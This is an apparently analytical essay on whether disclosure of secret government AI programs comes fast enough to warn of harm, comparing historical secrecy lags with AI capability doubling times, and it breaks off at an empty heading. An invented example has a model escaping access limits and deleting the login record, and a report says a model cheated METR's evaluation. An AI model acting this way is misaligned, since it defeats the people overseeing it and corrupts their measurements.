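# Whether Years-Late Disclosure Can Warn of Harm from a Secret AI Program

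## The question and what counts as a warning

Government secrecy has sometimes concealed serious harm, which reporters, courts and legislators have usually uncovered years or decades after it began. A secret AI program is the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence whose existence, capability or harms are hidden from the public, either because a government has classified them or because a government and a company have agreed to keep them secret. The truth about such a program may eventually come out too, but whether it would come out soon enough to help anyone depends on how the usual delay compares with the speed at which AI changes.

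The disclosure lag is the time from the start of a secret harm, or of the program that causes it, to the first credible public account. The case for pessimism depends on four premises.

- Premise 1: Harmful government secrets have typically stayed hidden for years or decades. The evidence is historical, and consists of cases in which both the start of the harm and the first credible account have a date.
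- Premise 2: AI capability changes a great deal within months. Researchers track this mainly through the capability doubling time, which is how long it takes for the length of task that a model can complete to double. Intelligence agencies have begun to think on the same scale. In a joint warning about AI that could cripple governments and businesses, the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.
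- Premise 3: A secret AI program would stay hidden about as long as older secrets did. Anyone who thinks that big secrets leak quickly will reject this. Estimates of how often insiders talk bear on it, and so do the AI secrets that have already come out.
- Premise 4: Serious harm could follow the first sign of danger within months. Nobody has measured this interval for a secret AI program, so the best anyone can do is to work through a range of assumptions.
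- Conclusion: Public disclosure at the historical pace would arrive after the harm.

The conclusion applies only to public disclosure, meaning an account that anyone can read. An inspector general or a congressional committee might learn of the danger much sooner and stop it without any publicity, so how quickly those channels work needs to be examined separately.

### How classification works

In the United States, a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), sets the rules for most official secrets. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which is part of the National Archives and supervises classification.

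An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage to national security that its release could cause. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The categories include cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. A powerful AI model built for an intelligence agency would easily fit several of them.

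The power to make the initial decision to classify belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and a limited number of people to whom they delegate it in writing. Far more people apply that decision afterwards, because anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it requires no special authority. One decision at the start of a program can therefore cover most of what its staff later write about it, including a memo about a malfunction.

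To see classified information, a person must pass an eligibility check, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they need that specific information for an authorised task. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't give access to every Top Secret file. For the most sensitive work, a few senior officials can create special access programs, which have stricter rules and admit only a "reasonably small" number of people. In extreme cases, an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone. These restrictions are a sensible defence against spies, but they also mean that an engineer who sees an AI system do something strange may not be free to ask the one colleague who would understand it.

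Classification is supposed to be temporary. The official who classifies a record sets a date or event for its release, normally no more than 25 years ahead. The default is ten years if the official cannot identify an earlier date. Records of permanent historical value also become public automatically at the end of the twenty-fifth year after their creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If a classified model misbehaved in 2026 and the official had chosen no earlier date, this rule would make the records public on 31 December 2051.

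Agency heads can delay even that date by exempting information under nine headings, including material that would impair American code-making and code-breaking, expose state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system, or reveal current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. Exempted records are generally due for release after 50 years, but agencies can seek to hold some for 75 and, with an appeals panel's approval, a few for even longer. Information about nuclear weapons design falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and has no release date. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David 2007) found that the automatic declassification program President Clinton created in 1995 opened large numbers of records, but that agencies exempted many of the high-level ones.

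The rules offer quicker routes in principle. Any member of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document for release, and can appeal a refusal. But the request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency may decline to confirm that the document exists. ISOO reported that the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and staff with access may challenge a classification they think improper. An agency head can also immediately tell people without clearance about an imminent threat to life. The law therefore permits a fast warning, but it leaves the decision to the officials who run the program, and nothing in the order requires them to give one.

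### Rivals, overseers and the public

A secret can reach three audiences that matter: rival states, cleared overseers such as inspectors general and congressional intelligence committees, and the public. Classification is aimed at rival states. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook in the Federation of American Scientists' library that predates the current classification order, describes the purpose of classification as keeping information from adversaries, and says that it can at most delay them, which "buys time". How much time it buys has long been disputed. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that one year was a more reasonable assumption. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, thought this contradicted the facts and cited a method of submarine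 detection that had stayed secret for years.

If the task force was even roughly right, a rival could know a secret for two decades before the automatic rule required its release to the public. A state that has stolen a design, or reached the same result independently, has little reason to announce it. Foreign governments' knowledge of a dangerous program is therefore no substitute for public knowledge, and the public may not even learn that the secret is out.

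Cleared overseers can also know something for a long time without the public hearing of it. An account that goes only to people cleared to receive it is a restricted disclosure. Through the second half of 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, privately told federal officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The officials worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dated the start of these conversations to the summer. The public warning came in December, months after the restricted disclosures began.

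Sometimes secret information becomes public because one person decides to speak. At a public hearing of the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. Twelve days later, an unnamed official confirmed that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in such systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). If Warner had said this only to people with security clearances, it might have stayed secret for years.

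Unlike the other routes, publication reaches everyone, including rivals, so officials who resist it are not always protecting themselves. A description of how a model escaped its controls could help people running a similar program abroad, or help someone steal the model. Leaked information also stays classified under Obama's order, so the officials best placed to confirm a true story may have no right to do so.

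### Warning and accountability

Disclosure can warn of harm or bring accountability for it. It works as a warning if it reaches someone who can prevent or limit the harm while there is still time. It brings accountability if it leads to compensation, punishment or reform, which can happen even when the disclosure comes very late. In the 1990s the US government paid families of hospital patients whom its doctors had injected with plutonium half a century earlier. The payments mattered, but they came too late to protect any of the patients.

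The 25-year rule is almost wholly a means of accountability rather than warning. According to the FAS handbook, critics of earlier automatic rules said they did little to inform the public about what its government was doing and at most helped historians. By contrast, the joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published on 5 December was a warning, though by one count it came months late. Their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they test for such weaknesses partly because finding them early "gives defenders time to act". They also moved the replacement of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat, so other organisations still had time to do the same.

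Whether a late disclosure can still serve as a warning depends on how the harm unfolds over time. An unlawful surveillance program that runs for ten years harms new people every year, so an exposé in the fifth year comes too late for those already harmed but can still warn of the harm to come. Reforms that follow one scandal may also prevent the next. A single, sudden and irreversible harm leaves no later harm to prevent. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger for an AI system that does its damage all at once than for one that misjudges benefit claims or watch-list entries year after year.

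### The chain from first sign to action

A warning succeeds only if five events happen in order: a first sign occurs, an insider recognises it, someone discloses it, others verify it, and someone with power acts. The first sign is the earliest event inside the program from which a competent observer could infer serious danger. An insider is anyone who knows enough about the secret to expose it.

Suppose, as an invented case, that an intelligence agency has trained a classified model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. One night in March the model, shut out of a test server, logs in with an administrator's password and deletes the record of the login. In April an engineer compares two backups, notices the missing entry and realises that the model removed it. The engineer reports this to the agency's inspector general in May. Nobody on the inspector general's staff has both access to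 the program and the expertise to interpret the evidence, so it takes until August to clear two specialists and have them reproduce the behaviour. The agency's director reads their findings and shuts the model down in September.

The warning window is the time from the first sign to the serious harm. The whole chain took six months. If the model would otherwise have caused a disaster in December, the window was nine months, so the warning worked and the public never needed to hear of it. The warning failed if the disaster came in July, after only four months, even though everyone involved behaved well.

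People can also break the chain outright. The engineer might have taken the missing entry for a software fault, or kept quiet for fear of prosecution. The director might have believed the specialists but kept the tool running because it was useful. And since developers replace models quickly, the specialists in August might have studied a version the agency had already retired, while its more capable successor was in use elsewhere.

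The example also shows why it is hard to reason from historical lags. A disclosure lag is usually measured from the start of the program, but the warning window starts at the first sign of danger, which may come years later. If a program stays secret and harmless for six years, then shows its first sign of danger and reaches the press a month later, the disclosure lag is more than six years even though the warning came within a month. A disclosure lag can also understate the time needed to prevent harm, because it ends at the first credible public account, before anyone has acted. The response time, from a believed warning to a measure that prevents or limits the harm, has to be added.

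### State programs and company models

The agency in the example owned its model. Such programs may exist, and American policy allows for them. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, but may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. President Trump also ordered a classified annex and a plan for high-security computing facilities. None of this proves that the government is training a model to rival the best commercial ones. The memorandum suggests the opposite, since one of its stated aims is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff.

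The other kind of secret AI program is a company's unreleased model that officials help to keep quiet. Developers routinely hold models back for months of testing, and they have a commercial motive to hold the best ones longer, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner than to competitors. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of these internal models. By late 2026 some officials could see much more. According to VandeHei, the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not establish why officials kept it secret. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White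 House had also declined to disclose the contents of the federal framework for testing models.

Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced, so a discovery that a company makes with its own money and machines ordinarily falls outside the classification system. An employee who reveals it may breach a contract, but does not face the penalties for exposing classified information merely because the company wanted it kept secret. That should make company secrets easier to leak than government ones. But the 25-year rule covers government records, and a company's private files have no release deadline, so they can stay closed forever if nobody leaks them.

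This distinction may not last. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report from December. Two unnamed sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. It was unclear whether the proposals would become formal requirements. If they did, company researchers would work under much the same restrictions as staff in a state program, and one of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. If Soghoian is right, the rules could keep findings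 from the American public after a rival's laboratories already had them.

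## How long harmful government secrets have stayed hidden

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that harmful government secrets have typically stayed hidden for years or decades. The table lists twelve American secrets, from the shortest disclosure lag to the longest. Each lag starts when the program began or, for a single event such as a massacre, when it happened. A public account counts as disclosure even if officials denied it or hardly anyone noticed.

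| Secret | Start | First public account | Lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Cambodia | 18 March 1969 | 9 May 1969 | 52 days | Leak to a newspaper |
| Abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, Iraq | October 2003 | 28 April 2004 | About 6 months | Leak of photographs to a broadcaster |
| Iran-Contra arms sales | August 1985 | 3 November 1986 | About 14 months | Leak to a Lebanese magazine |
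| My Lai massacre, Vietnam | 16 March 1968 | 13 November 1969 | About 20 months | Tip to a reporter |
| CIA secret prisons | March 2002 | 2 November 2005 | 3 years 7 months | Leak to a newspaper |
| NSA warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | 16 December 2005 | 4 years 2 months | Leak to a newspaper |
| COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups | 1956 | March 1971 | About 15 years | Outside discovery, through a burglary |
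| Nuclear bomb lost at sea from the carrier Ticonderoga | December 1965 | 1981 | About 15 years | Official release |
| MKUltra, the CIA's drug experiments | 13 April 1953 | June 1975 | 22 years | Official release |
| Corona spy satellites | February 1958 | February 1995 | 37 years | Official release |
| Plutonium injections of hospital patients | April 1945 | 1986 at the latest | Up to 41 years | Official release, by Congress |
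| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | June 1970 | February 2020 | Nearly 50 years | Leak of an internal history |

The twelve secrets stayed hidden for anywhere from seven weeks to half a century, with no typical length. The median is a little under ten years, but none lasted between five and fourteen years. Ten lasted more than a year, so the premise that disclosure comes years late is roughly right about the past, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long the next secret will last.

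All six secrets that lasted less than five years came out through a leak or a tip, while every official release took about fifteen years or more. Leaks can also be slow, as Crypto AG shows.

Several of the dates depend on what counts as a credible account. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than sixty countries. Crypto Museum dates its secret purchase by the CIA and West German intelligence to 12 June 1970, and its exposure by journalists to 11 February 2020. Hardly anyone knew who owned the company, and even its employees did not, according to *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. The journalists were able to expose the secret because someone leaked them a 96-page CIA history, according to the National Security Archive. But the Baltimore Sun had already reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the company's machines. If that report counts as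 credible, the lag is 25 years instead of almost 50. Similarly, the Washington Post described CIA interrogations at secret overseas sites in December 2002, almost three years before it revealed the network of prisons.

Corona is included as a comparison because it has no obvious victims. Its satellites photographed the Soviet bloc under cover of an Air Force program called Discoverer. President Eisenhower endorsed the project in February 1958, according to the CIA's *CORONA Declassified*, and the last satellite flew on 25 May 1972, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Historical Imagery Declassification Fact Sheet*. Corona's existence stayed classified for almost 23 more years, until President Clinton ordered the release of the pictures in 1995 (CIA, 1996). The White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) gave agencies another 18 months to hand them over. The government therefore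 took 37 years to admit the program, but reporters had written about American spy satellites long before 1995, so a well-read outsider would have known something of it much earlier.

### The bombing of Cambodia

On 15 March 1969 President Nixon authorised B-52 raids on North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral, and insisted on secrecy. The North Vietnamese would notice the bombs, but Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to hide the raids from Congress and the press, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

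Commanders briefed the bomber crews for a target in South Vietnam, but once the planes were in the air, a ground radar station directed them across the border. Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa air base, and on the afternoon before each raid a courier brought him the real targets in a plain envelope. After the raid, he burned every paper that showed the real targets and filled in the report with the coordinates in South Vietnam.

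Kissinger briefed a handful of congressional leaders. In the Pentagon, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a few others knew, but the secretary of the Air Force did not. Kissinger had suggested not telling even the bomber crews, but this was impossible because pilots and navigators could see from their instruments that they were over Cambodia. The first raid, on 18 March, used 48 bombers.

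The New York Times reported the raids on its front page on 9 May. The article, *Raids in Cambodia By U.S. Unprotested* (Beecher, 1969), attributed the news to sources in the Nixon administration. At Kissinger's request, the FBI tapped the phones of 17 officials but never caught the leaker. The Vietnam War Commemoration's official history page, *Operation MENU Begins*, gives the same dates for the first raid and the exposure, and also mentions taps on journalists.

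The disclosure lag was therefore 52 days, but the disclosure drew no great public reaction, and the secret raids continued for another year, to a total of 3,875 missions. When American troops entered Cambodia in 1970, Nixon told television viewers that for five years the United States had not moved against the bases there. Some senior officials still had not heard about the raids in 1972. In a recording from that May, reproduced in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon, John Connally, H. R. “Bob” Haldeman, and Henry A. Kissinger*, Nixon tells Connally, then treasury secretary, about them for the first time.

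Official confirmation began with Major Knight, who had resigned after misgivings about the false reports led to two bad performance ratings and a missed promotion. In December 1972 Knight wrote to Senator William Proxmire, who forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes waited for a good moment to use it. In March 1973 the committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the Pentagon left out every B-52 raid before May 1970. On 12 July, Hughes directly asked General George Brown, who had commanded the Air Force in Vietnam, about the earlier raids. Brown asked for a closed session and then confirmed the bombing. The defence secretary admitted it in public four days later.

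By then four years and four months had passed since the first raid. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates public knowledge from these hearings, although it also describes the newspaper story. That choice has some merit, because a short article with unnamed sources can be accurate and still leave Congress without enough proof to act.

### The CIA's drug experiments

MKUltra was a CIA program to find chemical, biological and radiological means of controlling human behaviour. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) dates its approval to 13 April 1953. The CIA acted partly out of fear of the Soviet Union, which it believed was trying to buy up the world's supply of LSD.

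On 19 November 1953, at a meeting of Army and CIA scientists, a CIA officer put LSD in a bottle of liqueur. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, was among those who drank it, and he learned about the drug only some twenty minutes later. He became paranoid over the following days. A CIA officer took him to New York to see a doctor whose research the CIA had secretly funded, and early on 28 November Olson fell to his death from a hotel window. The CIA's general counsel concluded that the death had resulted from an experiment, and the family received survivors' benefits. But according to the White House (1975), no government representative gave the family the full details for more than 21 years.

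The experiments then spread to people who had no connection with the CIA. From 1955, undercover officers of the Bureau of Narcotics gave drugs to unsuspecting Americans for the agency. Some victims were informers or suspected criminals, who would have made poor witnesses even if they had realized what had happened. The CIA's inspector general examined the responsible division in 1957 and failed to find these tests, but still stressed in the report the need "to conceal these activities from the American public in general".

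In the spring of 1963 John Vance, a member of the inspector general's staff, learned about the CIA's tests on unwitting people during another inspection. The inspector general's report of 26 July was so sensitive that only one copy existed. The CIA (2019) has since released it with deletions. Only two people in the division knew everything about the program, and they had written little of it down. The inspector general recommended ending tests on unwitting people in the United States. Richard Helms, who ran the agency's covert operations, argued for keeping the capability, but the tests stopped.

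This restricted disclosure worked, and it came twelve years before any public one, but by then the CIA had been running tests on unsuspecting Americans for eight years. The disclosure did not help the people the CIA had already drugged, because nobody told them.

The secret might have lasted much longer. In January 1973 Helms, by then the CIA's director, ordered the MKUltra files destroyed. The following year newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on people inside the United States, and President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to investigate. Its report, published in June 1975, described the LSD tests. *CIA's Skeletons Are Out of the Closet* (1975), an article of 11 June, repeated the report's finding that some subjects had been ill for hours or days. The Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that the 1975 account did not name Olson. By 11 July 1975, however,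 Ford's staff had drafted an apology to his widow and children.

Two Senate committees then looked for further records and found none. In 1977 a CIA employee answering a Freedom of Information request found seven boxes of records in the retired files of a budget office. They had escaped destruction because someone had misfiled them in 1970. The records covered 149 subprojects and showed that 86 universities and other institutions had taken part, compared with the 30 or so that the CIA had admitted to two years earlier.

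### What set the two lags

The FAS handbook lists the number of people who know a secret, the type of information and the security procedures among the main influences on how long the secret can last. Far more people knew about the Cambodia bombing than about MKUltra. Dozens of aircrew knew about the first raid, as did officials in Washington and radar crews in Vietnam. MKUltra's outside specialists usually knew nothing of the parallel work in their own field, and many researchers did not know that the CIA was paying them.

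However, a secret can last for years even when many people know it. COINTELPRO must have had many insiders, since FBI field offices proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370 of them. These included anonymous letters meant to break up marriages and false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. The program still stayed secret for about fifteen years. One reason may be that few insiders objected. *COINTELPRO* (1976), a Senate report by the Church Committee, cites testimony from the head of the unit that most of the people involved still did not think they had done anything wrong. Only one of the FBI witnesses had doubts about whether the programs were constitutional. By contrast, senior officials objected to the secret bombing of Cambodia from the beginning. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, supported the raids but wanted them to be public.

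Victims can expose a secret only if they know that they are victims and have a reason to speak. The people bombed in Cambodia knew. But North Vietnam could not complain without admitting that its troops were there, and Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, did not want those troops in his country. Kissinger later said that the original plan had been to acknowledge the first raid as soon as either government protested, which neither did. Most of MKUltra's victims did not know what had happened to them. Olson's family knew that he had died and received a benefits payment, but the official explanation was suicide.

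Physical evidence mattered less for the first disclosure than for what happened afterward. Beecher needed only sources for his story, so Knight's burning of papers did not prevent it, but the missing papers made it easier for the Pentagon to keep giving Congress false records. The destruction of the MKUltra files similarly hindered the committees of 1975, which had to work mainly from the inspector general's report and from witnesses who said they could not remember.

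The effect of penalties for talking is harder to judge. The wiretaps show that a leaker in 1969 had a good deal to fear, yet somebody leaked anyway. Knight, who had already suffered for raising doubts inside the Air Force, wrote to Congress only after he had left the service. Exposure of MKUltra would itself have punished many of the insiders. The inspector general noted that many doctors considered such research unethical and that participants were risking their professional reputations. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, they cannot show which difference mattered most.

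Journalists can also add to the delay. The New York Times knew about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping before the 2004 election but did not report it until December 2005, according to Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*.

### Where to start and stop the clock

The lag for MKUltra is about 22 years counted from the program's approval, 21 years and 7 months from the night Olson drank the LSD, and less than 12 years from the inspector general's objection in July 1963. All three figures are correct, so the choice of starting date can make the secret look short-lived or long-lived. It is also unclear which objection to count from. The CIA's director reprimanded two employees over Olson's death, and if that counts as an objection, the lag is again over 20 years.

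The choice of starting point makes little difference for some other secrets. The My Lai operation, the first killings and the first objection, from an American helicopter pilot, all came on the same morning. Laird objected to secrecy in Cambodia before the first raid, so counting from his objection would lengthen the lag by only a few weeks. The choice matters much more for Crypto AG, whose founder reached an understanding with American intelligence in 1951, 19 years before the purchase (National Security Archive, 2020). Counting from 1951 gives a lag of almost 70 years.

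The period for warning begins at the first sign of danger, which for MKUltra was surely Olson's collapse and death, only seven months after the program began. The CIA didn't end its tests on unwitting people until ten years after his death, and the public didn't hear of them for more than 21. Little of the delay in disclosure was due to late evidence.

The end of the lag can be just as uncertain. On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and newspapers published some of the documents they stole. A few carried the caption "COINTELPRO", a word that meant nothing to outsiders. According to Eddington, the NBC reporter Carl Stern did not notice it until March 1972, when he saw it on a routing slip. In the House Judiciary Committee's hearing *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, the chairman said that Stern then sued for the records and won them after an 18-month court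 battle. A strict reader could therefore add two or three years to the figure in the table.

But the FBI had formally ended the programs, citing security reasons, on 27 April 1971, only 50 days after the burglary and almost a year before Stern saw the slip. Fear of exposure was enough to make it do so. The date of the burglary therefore mattered more to the people the FBI was targeting than the date when anyone could explain what the word meant.

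### Missing secrets and famous ones

A list of exposed secrets leaves out those still hidden, which makes the usual lag before exposure look shorter than it is. Suppose a government started ten harmful secret programs in 2006. By 2026, six of them have been exposed, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 years. The other four have stayed hidden for 20 years, but the list doesn't include them.

A historian who studies only the six exposed programs finds an average lag of 5.5 years and a median of 4. Across all ten programs, the middle two lags are 8 and 14 years, so the true median is 11 years, nearly three times as long. Nobody can calculate the true average yet, because the four hidden programs will each stay secret for an unknown time beyond 20 years, but it must be above 11.3 years and will rise the longer they stay hidden. The historian also overestimates the chance of exposure within five years,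 putting it at two thirds (four of six) when it is 40% (four of ten).

If the historian knew that exactly four programs were still hidden, correcting the median would be easy, but nobody outside government knows the number. If ten were still hidden, the historian would have the same six cases and the same median of 4 years, but the true median for all sixteen programs would be more than 20 years.

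Relying on famous cases can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, toward longer times. A cover-up that lasts for decades makes a better story than one that ends within weeks, and people may not remember the shorter one as a secret at all. Suppose that of the six exposed programs, only the three longest, at 5, 8 and 14 years, become well known. Their average is 9 years, compared with 5.5 for all six. The two errors partly cancel out in this example, but there is no reason to expect that in general. Shocking harms may also attract more leakers and reporters, in which case the famous secrets would be the ones that came out unusually fast.

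The twelve real cases are famous and were deliberately chosen to include both quick and slow exposures, so the share that came out within five years is not an estimate for government secrets as a whole. They also come from a country with a free press, courts that can order the release of records, and a legislature that sometimes investigates intelligence agencies. Harmful secrets in a state without these might stay hidden much longer.

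All three cases that began after 2000 came out within five years, while all the long lags are in older cases. Secrets may now leak faster, but the recent lags would look short even if nothing had changed, because a program that began in 2001 and stays hidden for 40 years will not appear on any list until 2041.

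## How much AI changes during a delay

By the time a secret AI program becomes public, its staff may be using a much more capable model than the one the insider described. How much more capable depends on the capability doubling time. The best-known estimates of it come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They use the 50% time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is roughly how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

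### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

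A model then attempts every task, normally six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

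Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. Models also find some two-hour tasks easier than others, so they don't have an even chance at each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

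### How fast the horizon doubles

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later fit by METR, which included models released up to November 2025, gave 196 days (confidence interval 162 to 223), or about six and a half months. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run trend hardly moved, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (confidence interval 107 to 161), or about 4.3 months. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

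How fast AI appears to improve depends partly on which tasks METR chose. Its new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

A newer figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

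Several models released in between have no published horizon. After its May 2026 update, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having none. Its capacity is limited, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR tried but could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes to cheating by the model. METR could only estimate the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks in its older set were that long. More fundamentally, METR publishes horizons only for public models, so a secret one would not appear on its chart.

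### How far to trust the doubling time

The estimated horizon of any single recent model is very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The doubling time is more reliable because many errors affect every model alike. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as true experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

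ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which cannot be checked from the public data.

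AI has improved at a similar pace on WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relies on four AI models' estimates of how long people would need, because its creator had no money to time human researchers. Across ten leading models released between June 2023 and February 2026, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. The creator's own estimates of the human times for three of the problems were well below the AI models' estimates, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. This is weaker support than a fully independent measurement, because the method copies METR's and nobody measured the human times, but the tasks are different from METR's.

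A narrower test measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can solve without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put this at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which is consistent with the 30 minutes that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for mathematics. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast that the time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra has already passed seven minutes and may have reached 30.

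Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. If OpenAI's tasks were comparable with METR's, the 50% horizon would be around three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that Faisal reported.

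A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change the doubling time, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. Naam found that, by OpenAI's internal measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is the best reason to think that a doubling time of 4.3 months is too short for work in general. However, four months of data from one company is limited evidence. Some of the company's tasks may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80%.

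### The growth formula

If capability doubles every D months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 12-month delay contains about 2.8 doublings, which multiply to a factor of about 7 (2^2.8). The table gives the factor for other delays.

| Delay | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
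| 6 months | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 7 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 48 times | 11 times |
| 72 months | About 110,000 times | About 1,250 times |

Suppose an insider at a secret program sees a model that can handle tasks that take one working week, and the story takes two years to come out. If the program kept pace with the shorter doubling time, its current model by then could handle tasks that take 48 weeks, or about a working year.

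Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in growth over long delays. METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days gives growth by a factor of 5 to 11 over one year, but 23 to 113 over two. The newer figure of 3.6 months gives a factor of 10 over one year and about 100 over two. The bombing of Cambodia stayed secret for only 52 days, and over a delay that short, all of these estimates give a factor below 1.5.

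### What the factor does not measure

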